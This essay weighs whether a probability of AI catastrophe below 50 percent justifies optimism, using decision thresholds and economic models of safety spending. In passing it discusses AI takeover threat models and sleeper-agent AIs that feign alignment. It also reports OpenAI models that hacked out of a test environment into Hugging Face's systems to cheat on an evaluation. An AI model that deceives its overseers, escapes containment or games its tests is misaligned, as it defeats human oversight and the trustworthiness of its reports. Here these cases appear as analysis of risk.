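# Does a probability of AI catastrophe below 50 percent justify optimism or call for urgent priority?

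## What a probability of doom says and how a decision uses it

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent disaster. The term seems to have started in 2009 as shorthand on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. It reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and two eminent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn about where the technology was heading. Interviewers now ask company heads and journalists for their P(doom), and the answers range from almost zero to almost 100 percent.

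People worry about catastrophe because several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and nobody knows how to guarantee its alignment. An aligned system pursues what its developers or users intend, and people might be unable to stop one that pursued something else. People might also use very capable AI to fight worse wars or to seize power. The benefits people hope for are similarly large, including cures for most diseases, great wealth, and perhaps much longer lives.

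Many people who expect AI to turn out well still put their p(doom) at 1, 10 or 20 percent. Some find that number reassuring because the good outcome is much more likely than the bad one. Others think a one-in-ten chance of losing everything should be every government's top priority. Still others think the benefits are worth the risk, or that the number is too flimsy to base any decision on. Some of this disagreement is about substance, but much of it arises because people use one number for several different events and decisions.

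### What the number refers to

Two people who both say "10 percent" may mean different things. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists some of the possible meanings: AI kills everyone within five or ten years; AI kills everyone within 80 to 200 years; if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work), everyone dies shortly afterward; or if someone builds superintelligence, everyone dies shortly afterward.

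A person's probability of doom can more than double depending on how severe an outcome must be to count as doom. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published a set of estimates that *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* breaks down. He gave a 22 percent chance that AI systems take over, with most people staying alive in about half of those scenarios. He gave a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes such as more destructive wars. He also gave a 46 percent chance that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years, which includes the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for deaths without takeover, and another 15 for other kinds of failure. If someone had casually asked Christiano for his probability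 of doom, he could honestly have answered either 20 or 46 percent.

People disagree about whether a future like that counts as doom. Suppose that AI systems take the rest of the universe and leave humans to live comfortably in the solar system forever. Some people would call this a fine result. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, it is an existential catastrophe, which means either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could be worth. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* therefore distinguishes between "doom", "extinction" and "x-risk" (existential risk). A person could put the probability of doom at 10 percent while regarding an existential catastrophe as close to certain.

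A probability of doom also depends on how large a role AI must play in the disaster for it to count. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote that he had long put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century well above 2 percent, because of dangers such as nuclear war and climate change. He expected AI to be causally involved in any such event, because it would be involved in everything. But he gave only about 2 percent to the narrower claim that the current race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction.

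Differences in dates and conditions distort comparisons just as much. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century, and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if they do, has an unconditional figure of 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent (leaving aside dangers from weaker systems). A colleague with the same opinions who answers the conditional question will say 20 percent, so they will seem to disagree even though they don't. Similarly, someone who believes that today's language models will never lead to AGI, but that AGI will be very hard to align once it comes, can give a tiny probability of catastrophe by 2030 and a large one by 2100.

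A probability of doom also depends on how governments and companies respond to the danger, though one commenter on King's post complained that the term p(doom) makes it sound like a constant of physics. Christiano's estimates already included the efforts he expected people to make. He gave 15 percent to a takeover by systems that humans build. He thought the figure would be more like 50 percent with no effort to avoid one, though he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent idea. Some people arrive at a low number because they assume humanity will slow down and take care as the danger approaches. Such a number is not an argument against taking care, because it depends on people doing so.

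A probability of doom can also overstate the risk. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* is a LessWrong discussion of objections to the term by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known pessimists about AI. One participant considers the probability of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques, and points out that developers will use whatever techniques exist by then. A figure that assumes present techniques could therefore be much higher than the actual risk.

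Finally, one person can give two probabilities for the same event. Hinton has given more than 50 percent as his independent impression and 10 to 20 percent once he takes other people's opinions into account. Both are reasonable to report, but someone who hears only the first will get a very different idea of Hinton's view than someone who hears only the second.

### Whether a good outcome is more likely than not

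Suppose the definitions are settled and someone's p(doom) is 20 percent. The simplest use of the number is to compare it with 50 percent. It is lower, so catastrophe is less likely than not, and anyone who had to bet at even odds should bet against it.

That is a good forecast, but slightly weaker than it looks, because an outcome without doom need not be good. On Christiano's numbers, there was an 80 percent chance that most humans would not die in the ten years after powerful AI, but only a 54 percent chance that humanity would get through those years without irreversibly spoiling its future.

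Comparing a probability with one half ignores the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* describes how a clinician may treat a patient for malaria when malaria is not very probable, because the disease kills quickly. The same clinician will want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy, because the treatment is so harsh. The doctor does not ask in either case whether the disease is more likely than not. Belief comes in degrees, but treatment is a yes-or-no decision, and *Rational decision making in medicine* describes a threshold as the link between the two.

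The usual way to find the threshold is to compare expected values. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a 10 percent chance of losing $1,000 has an expected value of minus $100. The rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the one with the lowest expected loss when all the outcomes are losses.

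### Whether a precaution is worth its cost

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss if it happens, and C the cost of a precaution. Let r be the share of the risk that the precaution removes, so r = 1 means it removes all of the risk and r = 0.1 means it removes one-tenth.

Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, one pays C for certain and still faces the remaining risk, for an expected total of C + (1 − r)pL. The precaution is worth having when the second sum is smaller:

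C + (1 − r)pL < pL

Subtracting (1 − r)pL from both sides leaves C < rpL, and dividing by rL gives

p > C/(rL).

The right-hand side is the precaution threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which this particular precaution is worth its cost.

A house worth 300,000 dollars with a 0.5 percent chance each year of burning down has an expected loss of 1,500 dollars a year. Insurance that pays for the whole house leaves a fire as likely as before but removes the financial loss, so the arithmetic is the same as for a measure with r = 1. At a premium of 1,200 dollars, the threshold is 1,200/300,000, or 0.4 percent. The actual risk is higher, so the owner should buy the insurance. A sprinkler system that costs 400 dollars a year and prevents half of such fires has a threshold of 400/(0.5 × 300,000), or about 0.27 percent, so it is also worth buying for an owner without insurance. An owner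 who buys insurance can still be 99.5 percent sure that the house will be standing at the end of the year. Buying it doesn't make her a pessimist, and her confidence isn't a reason to cancel it.

In practice many people would pay more than 1,500 dollars. Losing a whole house is more than 200 times as bad for most families as losing 1,500 dollars, because each extra unit of consumption tends to add less well-being than the one before (diminishing marginal utility). If the owner measures L and C in well-being instead of dollars, the loss grows relative to the premium and the threshold falls further.

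The right threshold is 50 percent only when C = rL/2, that is, when the precaution costs half of the loss it would avert if the catastrophe were certain. For the insured house, that would mean a premium of 150,000 dollars a year. Some precautions against AI may be this expensive in proportion, but one would have to show it for each of them. A measure that costs a thousandth of the loss and removes only a tenth of the risk has a threshold of 1 percent. If a measure costs more than rL, its threshold is above 100 percent and no probability can justify it.

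The same formula applies in medicine. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) consider patients who have had a blood clot and may have another. Anticoagulant drugs make a second clot less likely but can cause serious bleeding. Their rule is to treat when the risk of a second clot without treatment exceeds the harm of the treatment divided by the proportion by which it reduces that risk. This is C/(rL), with a second clot as the unit of loss. They mention that many guidelines count a recurrence risk above 30 percent over five years as high and 15 percent as intermediate, but they find it unclear how these cut-offs were calculated.

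When the formula is applied to AI, p is the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes the precaution being considered, so a forecast that already assumes the precaution will be too low. Also, r need not be close to 1. A participant in the Yudkowsky discussion thought that people in AI safety talk too much about eliminating risks and too little about reducing them. The formula supports paying attention to reduction, because even a small reduction in a large risk can be worthwhile if it costs little.

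### Whether to build the technology at all

A precaution leaves the project in place. A different calculation applies to the project itself. Let G be the gain if the technology works out well and L the loss if it ends in catastrophe, both relative to the status quo, which counts as zero. Building then has a probability 1 − p of yielding G and a probability p of costing L, and its expected value is positive when

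(1 − p)G − pL > 0.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives G > p(G + L), and so

p < G/(G + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe below which building has positive expected value. It equals 50 percent only when the gain and the loss are the same size.

| Size of the loss | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| One-ninth of the gain | 90% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% |
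| 4 times the gain | 20% |
| 9 times the gain | 10% |
| 99 times the gain | 1% |

The table can also be read backwards. Anyone who puts p(doom) at 20 percent, reasons by expected value and favors building is committed to the view that the loss is less than four times as large as the gain. That view may be right, but it is a claim about what the future is worth, and no forecast can establish it.

This formula also has an equivalent in medicine. For a patient who may have a disease, Djulbegovic and colleagues give the classic threshold for treatment as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. If we think of refusing to build as the treatment, its benefit is the loss L avoided in a world that was heading for catastrophe, and its harm is the gain G forgone in a world that would have been fine. The threshold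 is then 1/(1 + L/G), which is G/(G + L) again.

People sometimes confuse the break-even risk with the forecast. Aaronson wrote about his "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and said it might be as high as 0.02. Some readers took this as his estimate of the danger from AI, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked him why he thought it was "merely" 2 percent. But a break-even risk of 2 percent means that the loss is 49 times as large as the gain, however likely the catastrophe actually is. Aaronson's forecast for extinction, when he gave it, was also about 2 percent, which probably added to the confusion. *Quick polls on AGI doom* separates the two by asking respondents first for their P(doom) and then for the P(doom) at which developing AGI becomes unacceptable. For the second answer,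 it suggests considering how good the other outcomes would be and whether people alive at the time might live indefinitely.

The p in this formula is the probability of catastrophe if someone builds the technology, so the woman whose unconditional figure is 10 percent would have to use her conditional figure of 20 percent. The status quo is also not a safe baseline. Aaronson thought that the AI race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in ending it, and on that view part of G is the benefit of preventing other catastrophes. The formula compares only building with not building, but building later is a third option with its own gain, loss and probability.

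Expected value has limits. Because it is an average, it is a good guide to a bet that one can make many times, but less obviously to one that nobody can repeat after losing. If the loss L has no upper bound, the break-even risk drops to zero, and even a far-fetched danger is enough to rule the technology out. The calculation also leaves out whether the people who would bear the loss agreed to the gamble.

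## The case for optimism when a good outcome is more likely than not

Someone with a p(doom) of 20 percent thinks AI will probably not end in catastrophe, and many people in this position call themselves optimists. Some of them mean only that a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. Other optimists think the usual estimates are far too high and the real risk is closer to 1 percent. Still others mean that people should stay hopeful about the work, because those who expect to fail tend to stop trying. These are different claims, and each needs its own defense.

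### Elon Musk's forecast

The best-known forecast that AI will probably turn out well comes from Elon Musk. At an investment summit in Riyadh in October 2024, he said that AI was "most likely going to be great", with a chance of perhaps 10 to 20 percent that it "goes bad". That leaves an 80 to 90 percent chance of a good outcome. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*, reports that he also called AI a significant existential threat that people should watch closely. Musk's AI company, xAI, was reportedly in talks at the time to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion.

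His tone has become more relaxed since then. Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that Musk predicted in July 2025 that AI far beyond human intelligence would most likely be good for humanity. He had also somewhat reconciled himself to a bad outcome, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. A year later, in an interview with The Economist (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026), he called "incredible abundance for all" the most likely outcome and said he had decided to look on the bright side. He also said that humans are unlikely to be in control in ten years' time. So the good outcome he forecasts seems to be one in which humans have lost control, which some people would call doom.

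The transcript of Musk's 2026 interview shows that the interviewer brought up the figure of 10 to 20 percent for the risk. Musk answered that the risk was "not zero" and, when she asked again, that the universe will probably end in heat death anyway. Some outlets, including NDTV in *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade*, reported that he still put the risk at 10 to 20 percent. Two months later, according to the Russian news site Life.ru in *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026), he told China Media Group that he saw about a 90 percent chance of a good scenario and a 10 percent chance of a bad one.

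The blogger Scott Alexander gave a fuller argument for this kind of forecast in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), although he put the risk higher, at about 33 percent. An AI that could invent weapons to kill everyone, while hiding from people who would switch it off, would have to be much smarter than any human genius. Before anyone builds such a system, people will probably have AIs about as smart as human geniuses that mostly do what people ask. Millions of these AIs could work on alignment or defenses, and Alexander expects them to arrive in time.

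Alexander also says this could fail if some of the helpful systems are what he calls sleeper agents, which behave well until they get a chance to pursue something else. If people asked a sleeper agent to solve alignment, it would give them a convincing answer that didn't work. He thinks survival is more likely than not, but he finds it very plausible that everyone dies.

### What an 80 percent chance of success leaves open

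If catastrophe is less likely than not, the outlook is positive in the sense that the most likely outcome is good. The average outcome could still be bad, because it also depends on how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

Suppose we score the good outcome as a gain of 100 and a world without the technology as zero. Here is the same 80/20 bet with three different losses:

| Size of the loss | Most likely outcome | Expected value |
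|---|---|---|
| 100 | +100 | 80 − 20 = +60 |
| 400 | +100 | 80 − 80 = 0 |
| 900 | +100 | 80 − 180 = −100 |

Every row uses the same 80/20 forecast. By the break-even formula, the bet has positive expected value only if the gain exceeds a quarter of the loss. At 90/10, the gain only has to exceed a ninth of the loss. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 400, the seemingly small difference between Musk's 20 percent and 10 percent raises the expected value from zero (80 − 80) to +50 (90 − 40).

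In the Economist interview, Musk said that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it, because the most likely outcome is abundance. That forecast isn't enough to justify his conclusion, because it is consistent with all three rows of the table. If the button would permanently end AI development and the risk is 20 percent, not pressing it has positive expected value only in the first row.

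The interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked Musk whether he would get into one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 percent chance of blowing up. Such a rocket would most likely arrive safely, but hardly anyone would want to fly in it. Musk then said that all people can try to do is "minimize the probability of the bad outcome". This is sensible, and it would be sensible even if the bet were clearly worth taking, because people can still make a good bet safer.

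### The argument that the risk is about 1 percent

A low enough estimate avoids much of this difficulty. At 1 percent, building has positive expected value unless the loss is at least 99 times as large as the gain. AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose defended roughly that estimate for human extinction in "AI is easy to control", a 2023 essay on their website AI Optimists. They thought the risk deserved some attention but was not the main danger facing the world.

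Their central comparison is between AI systems and children. Parents can't see or edit what goes on in a child's brain, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and most children still grow up reasonably kind. Developers have much better tools. They can read every number inside a neural network and change it directly with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each number in whichever direction improves the system's performance. Pope and Belrose argue that if a system were secretly planning to kill its developers, the parts of the network that held the plan would be doing nothing useful, so gradient descent would turn them into something that improved performance.

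Developers can also test an AI in ways that nobody can test a person, by putting it through large numbers of simulated situations and resetting its memory each time so that it never adapts to the tests. Pope and Belrose expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next one, and think this could continue up to very high levels of capability.

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that even if there is an easy way to control AI, people may not use it. Someone who badly wants to make money or win a war may decide that the best way is to build an AI that badly wants the same thing. Other people will build uncontrolled systems out of curiosity, or because they think it's wrong to make AI subservient. Byrnes therefore expects a future with both well-supervised AIs and AIs that ruthlessly seek power, where survival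 depends on regulation and on whether defense is easier than attack. He leans toward pessimism about the outcome. He accepts that reasonable people disagree, but he doesn't think anyone who considered the question carefully could put the chance of a catastrophic takeover as low as 1 percent.

Byrnes's other main objection is that Pope and Belrose drew their evidence from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn mostly by predicting human text. He expects the most powerful AI to work more like a brain and keep learning while in use. Such a system changes whenever it does anything, so earlier experiments may not describe its current behavior. He adds that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it, so the argument about secret plans evidently doesn't apply to every kind of learning.

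Belrose answered that her arguments don't depend on language models and hold as long as developers adjust the network directly instead of only offering it rewards from outside. She said developers could let a system keep learning during the experiments and see what happens. If continual learning makes a system unstable, that should damage its abilities as well as its alignment. Byrnes clarified that he was only asking defenders of brain-like AI to make a new argument for it, not claiming that it must be hard to control.

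Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, thought that having each generation of AI control the next would work if every generation were truly aligned and passed its alignment on. But developers might have only enough safeguards to stop a system from doing harm while they get useful work out of it. Such a system could cooperate until its tasks became too hard for people to check, much like Alexander's sleeper agents. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* makes the related objection that developers who get this wrong will be dead, so they can't correct the system and try again.

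Byrnes's point about people who don't use the solution seems the hardest to answer, because Pope and Belrose's reasons are mostly about what a careful developer can do. For the risk to be as low as 1 percent, nearly everyone with access to powerful AI would also have to be careful, or careful people would have to be able to stop the rest.

More recent evidence also counts somewhat against them. In July 2026 OpenAI said that two of its models had hacked out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, the company said the models did this to cheat on an internal evaluation. Cheating on a test is far from plotting to kill everyone. But Pope and Belrose expected gradient descent to remove bad behavior because such behavior doesn't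 improve performance, and cheating can raise a model's score.

### Optimism that relies on warnings

Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, gave a more moderate estimate in a 2019 conversation with the research group AI Impacts. He thought there was about a 90 percent chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe even without extra work by longtermists, people who give great weight to how present choices affect the far future. He expected researchers to see problems coming and fix them, since nobody wants to build an unaligned AI. He was also less worried than most about companies racing each other. A company that moves a little faster gets a little more power but makes extinction a little more likely, which he considered a bad trade for the company itself.

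Much of this optimism depends on AI improving gradually. Shah put the chance of doom at 70 percent if AI's abilities jumped suddenly, though he was far less sure of that number. His overall figure of 10 percent implies that he gave a sudden jump at most about a one-in-seven chance, since 0.7 × 1/7 is 0.1.

The break-in at Hugging Face looks like the sort of warning Shah had in mind. Hugging Face's cofounder Thomas Wolf called it a wake-up call, and some members of Congress demanded more regulation. Shah's forecast depends on whether developers then solve the underlying problem or apply a quick fix that fails in stronger systems, and the alarm doesn't show which they will do. He named this question as a likely source of his disagreement with pessimists.

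Shah's number is also a poor reason to stop working on safety, because he assumed that longtermists would do nothing extra. In the same series of conversations, Christiano estimated that AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10 percent (his estimates in 2023 were higher). The newsletter that summarized his view called this relatively optimistic, but he also thought a concerted effort could reduce the loss to 5 percent. If he was right, that effort would be worth up to 5 percent of the value of the future, which is a lot more than anyone was spending.

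### An optimist who finds 2.6 percent intolerable

The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein is both more optimistic than Shah and more obviously alarmed. He made his estimate in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Adelstein lists five things that all have to happen first, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it have happened:

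| Step toward catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Roughly present training methods fail to align them | 30% |
| More sophisticated methods fail too | 30% |
| People don't shut the AI down after near misses | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

Multiplying these gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 percent. This estimate covers only misaligned AI that kills or disempowers everyone. He adds roughly another 8 percent for the chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways.

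Adelstein calls himself a rosy optimist by the standards of people who have studied the question, but he also calls his one-in-forty estimate insane. That is higher than most people's chance of dying in a car accident, and he guesses it's about the same as the risk of riding in a car driven by a ten-year-old who has never driven before. No parent would put a child in that car just because it will almost certainly arrive safely. So he thinks the world should do much more to prevent a catastrophe, and he encourages readers to look for jobs in alignment.

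His optimism about what will happen is consistent with his alarm about what could happen, because the alarm depends on how much he thinks there is to lose. His optimism is also fairly sensitive to the probability he gives each step. He notes that someone who gives every step 80 percent ends up at about one in three, which was Alexander's estimate. Moderate disagreements about each step can lead to final estimates that differ by a factor of more than ten.

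### Hope as a way of working

Optimism can also be a practical choice, because someone who is sure of failing has little reason to try and may give up on something that would have helped. Part of Adelstein's complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares is that a reader who believes doom is nearly certain may conclude that everything except a global ban is futile, and so neglect alignment research that Adelstein considers hugely important.

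I think the complaint is right, but the hope it supports is about r, the share of the risk that an effort removes in the precaution formula, rather than about p. Someone who believes r is zero won't take any precaution, whatever p is, while someone who puts p at 90 percent and thinks good work could halve it has a strong reason to do that work. A very low p can also weaken effort, because it leaves less to prevent. So people can keep working without believing that things will probably go well, as long as they think their work makes a difference.

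Musk has suggested a more direct way for optimism to help. The Chinese business site Huxiu summarized his October 2026 conversation with his biographer Walter Isaacson in *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). According to that summary, an AI trained on text full of stories about machines destroying humanity may absorb the hostility in them, so the technology industry should offer a constructive picture of the future. This is speculative. Even if it's true, it supports changing the text AI systems are trained on, which developers could do without becoming more confident themselves.

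Confidence can also keep the people best placed to reduce a danger from noticing it. Byrnes complained that researchers building AI very different from language models were reading Pope and Belrose's essay as confirmation that their own work was practically free of risk, though he thought its arguments didn't apply to that work. Financial interest can have a similar effect. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* describes Musk's choice to look on the bright side as one that "conveniently serves his own interests", since his companies sell AI and robots. A convenient belief may still be true, but the evidence for it deserves closer scrutiny.

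### If nobody can stop AI

Musk's relaxed tone comes largely from another belief, that nobody can stop AI. But in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, according to *Elon Musk, interviu*, from the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro. He then started xAI. By July 2026 he was telling The Economist that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to, and that his philosophy was to "enjoy the ride".

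If he's right, nobody can choose whether to build, so the break-even risk can't guide any decision. But the probability of catastrophe doesn't change. A passenger who learns that the plane can't turn back may as well stop worrying about whether boarding was a mistake, but the flight is no safer. Inevitability can justify resignation, and perhaps some peace of mind, but optimism has to be based on the forecast.

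Musk's evidence is also weaker than his conclusion. Huxiu reports that he told Isaacson no individual can halt a worldwide competition. That is surely true, but it doesn't show that governments and companies couldn't slow it down together.

Musk also concluded from this that, since he can't stop AI, he would rather take part and perhaps steer it than watch from outside. His involvement helps only if it makes AI safer, and his history is discouraging. By his account in the *Elon Musk on AI* transcript, he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, Anthropic later split off from OpenAI, and this unintentionally sped up AI.

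Musk also acts as if something can be done. In the same interview, he proposed that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and that they give their competitors a week or two to examine new models before release. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Musk said "immediately" when Minton Beddoes asked when this should start. Reviews like these might remove only a small share of the risk, but they would take little effort, so they could be worth having even if the risk is at the low end of his estimates.

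## The case that a small chance of catastrophe is enough to make it a priority

In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists many other signatories, including professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology. The statement is about what people should do and includes no probability, so someone whose p(doom) is 2 percent and someone whose p(doom) is 60 percent could both sign it.

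A calculation by the mathematician Timothy Gowers helps explain why even a small chance of catastrophe can be enough to make it a priority. In 2026 his colleague Jacob Tsimerman founded an institute to bring other mathematicians into AI safety, and Gowers joined its advisory panel because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. He means 0.1 percentage points, since eight million is a thousandth of the eight billion people alive.

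Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 50 percent to 49.9 percent saves as many expected lives as cutting it from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. The second cut may be harder to achieve, because it removes a tenth of the risk. This comparison leaves out cost. If $10 billion of research achieved either cut, each expected life saved would cost about $1,200, which is extremely cheap.

### What avoiding a one percent chance of death is worth

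Governments compare lives with costs by using the value of a statistical life, which is the total people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death that add up to one death averted. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists estimate these sums by asking people directly, or from what people pay for smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. American agencies use a value of roughly $10 million.

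The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). The amount is large because the spending would protect all the remaining years of a person's life, perhaps 40 of them. If the danger comes once in the next two decades, Jones thinks spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works.

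The precaution formula gives a similar result. A program that costs 1 percent of GDP every year for ten years costs about $8,500 per person. If it removes a tenth of the risk, its threshold is

8,500/(0.1 × 10,000,000) = 0.85%.

This program would be huge, costing the United States around $280 billion a year. But Musk's 10 to 20 percent, Shah's 10 percent and Adelstein's 2.6 percent are well above the threshold, and even Pope and Belrose's 1 percent is slightly above it. An optimist who thinks the program would work this well therefore has reason to support it.

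Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. Americans responded by cutting economic activity so much that the country lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones admits that the comparison is limited, because the pandemic was fairly short and there is little sign that 4 percent was the right amount. In 2020 he and two colleagues estimated that avoiding the pandemic altogether would have been worth 28 percent of GDP, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

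Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises another difficulty with the Covid comparison in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. People could see that Covid killed and knew what they were giving up to avoid it, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it's less clear what spending would achieve. He asks whether climate change is a better parallel, although its probabilities are also easier to predict than AI's. He estimates that the United States spends roughly 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on preventing climate change.

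### Jones's model

To find the best amount to spend, Jones considers a person with income y who spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. The probability of catastrophe is δ(x), which falls as x rises. If there is no catastrophe, the person goes on to enjoy a future life worth V. The best choice of x maximizes

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

where u(c) is well-being from consumption now and β is a discount for having to wait for the future. At the best x, the last dollar does equally good work whether the person consumes it or spends it on safety:

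u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

The left side is the well-being that one more dollar of consumption would bring. The right side is the amount by which a dollar of safety spending lowers the risk, multiplied by the value of surviving. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, Jones can rearrange this as

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years of American consumption at $56,000 a year. Jones first tries deliberately low numbers, with an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 1.8 percent of GDP.

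For a fuller answer, he has to assume how the risk falls as spending grows. He uses the curve

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is how quickly the money works. In his baseline case the risk is 1 percent, it arrives once, in ten years' time, and money can remove at most half of it. A full year's GDP removes half of that half. In slides from August 2025, Jones puts this in plain words: spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. He gives no weight to future generations in this case.

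In the baseline case he finds that the best spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year until the danger has passed. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Best spending per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with a 1% risk | 15.8% of GDP |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
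| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% |

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of them, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or when money does little to reduce it. In the baseline case, the best level drops to zero if the assumed risk is only 0.1 percent or if spending is a fifth as effective.

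### A problem with the results

These figures are surprisingly high, and they don't fit the value of life that Jones starts from. In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP cuts the risk by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but it costs about $85,000 per person. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and cuts the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000.

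The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones uses a decade of GDP as the unit of income when he calculates how much the spending achieves, but a single year of consumption as the unit when he values a life at 180 units. Lives therefore count for ten times too much relative to the cost of saving them.

The formula for the best spending multiplies the risk by the value of life, so making lives worth a tenth as much has the same effect as making the risk a tenth as large. Once corrected, the published baseline results therefore apply to risks ten times higher than the ones Jones gives. The best spending is 15.8 percent of GDP at a risk of 10 percent, and 8.3 percent at a risk of 5 percent. With the baseline assumptions about effectiveness, it is zero until the risk reaches about 2.4 percent. The simulations have the same problem, so many more of them should have come out at zero.

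The case for very large spending still holds if the probability of catastrophe is 5 or 10 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was one of those two figures, depending on the question. At 1 percent, the case depends on finding precautions that work better than his baseline assumes. The program in the earlier example, which cost 1 percent of GDP for ten years, removed a tenth of the risk, but on Jones's curve it would remove only about a thirtieth.

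His curve is an assumption, though, and it may be too pessimistic about the first few billion dollars, which can go to the most promising work. In his slides, Jones claims more modestly that it's straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, which is about $100 billion, or $300 per American. If the risk is 1 percent, spending that much is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to 0.997 percent or less.

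Lashkari doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development as neatly as the model requires. Most proposals for reducing the risk also change how fast companies build AI, so their cost includes delayed or lost benefits. He puts investment in AI at about 1 percent of American GDP at the time, so a safety program of 15.8 percent of GDP would have been about 16 times as large, and it's hard to imagine what the money would have gone to.

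### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should act even if future generations don't matter at all, because a catastrophe could kill billions of people who are already alive. They think governments shouldn't rely on the well-known argument that extinction would stop an enormous number of future people from ever living. They note that many people don't accept that this would be an overwhelming loss. The argument could also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today in exchange for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would never accept that.

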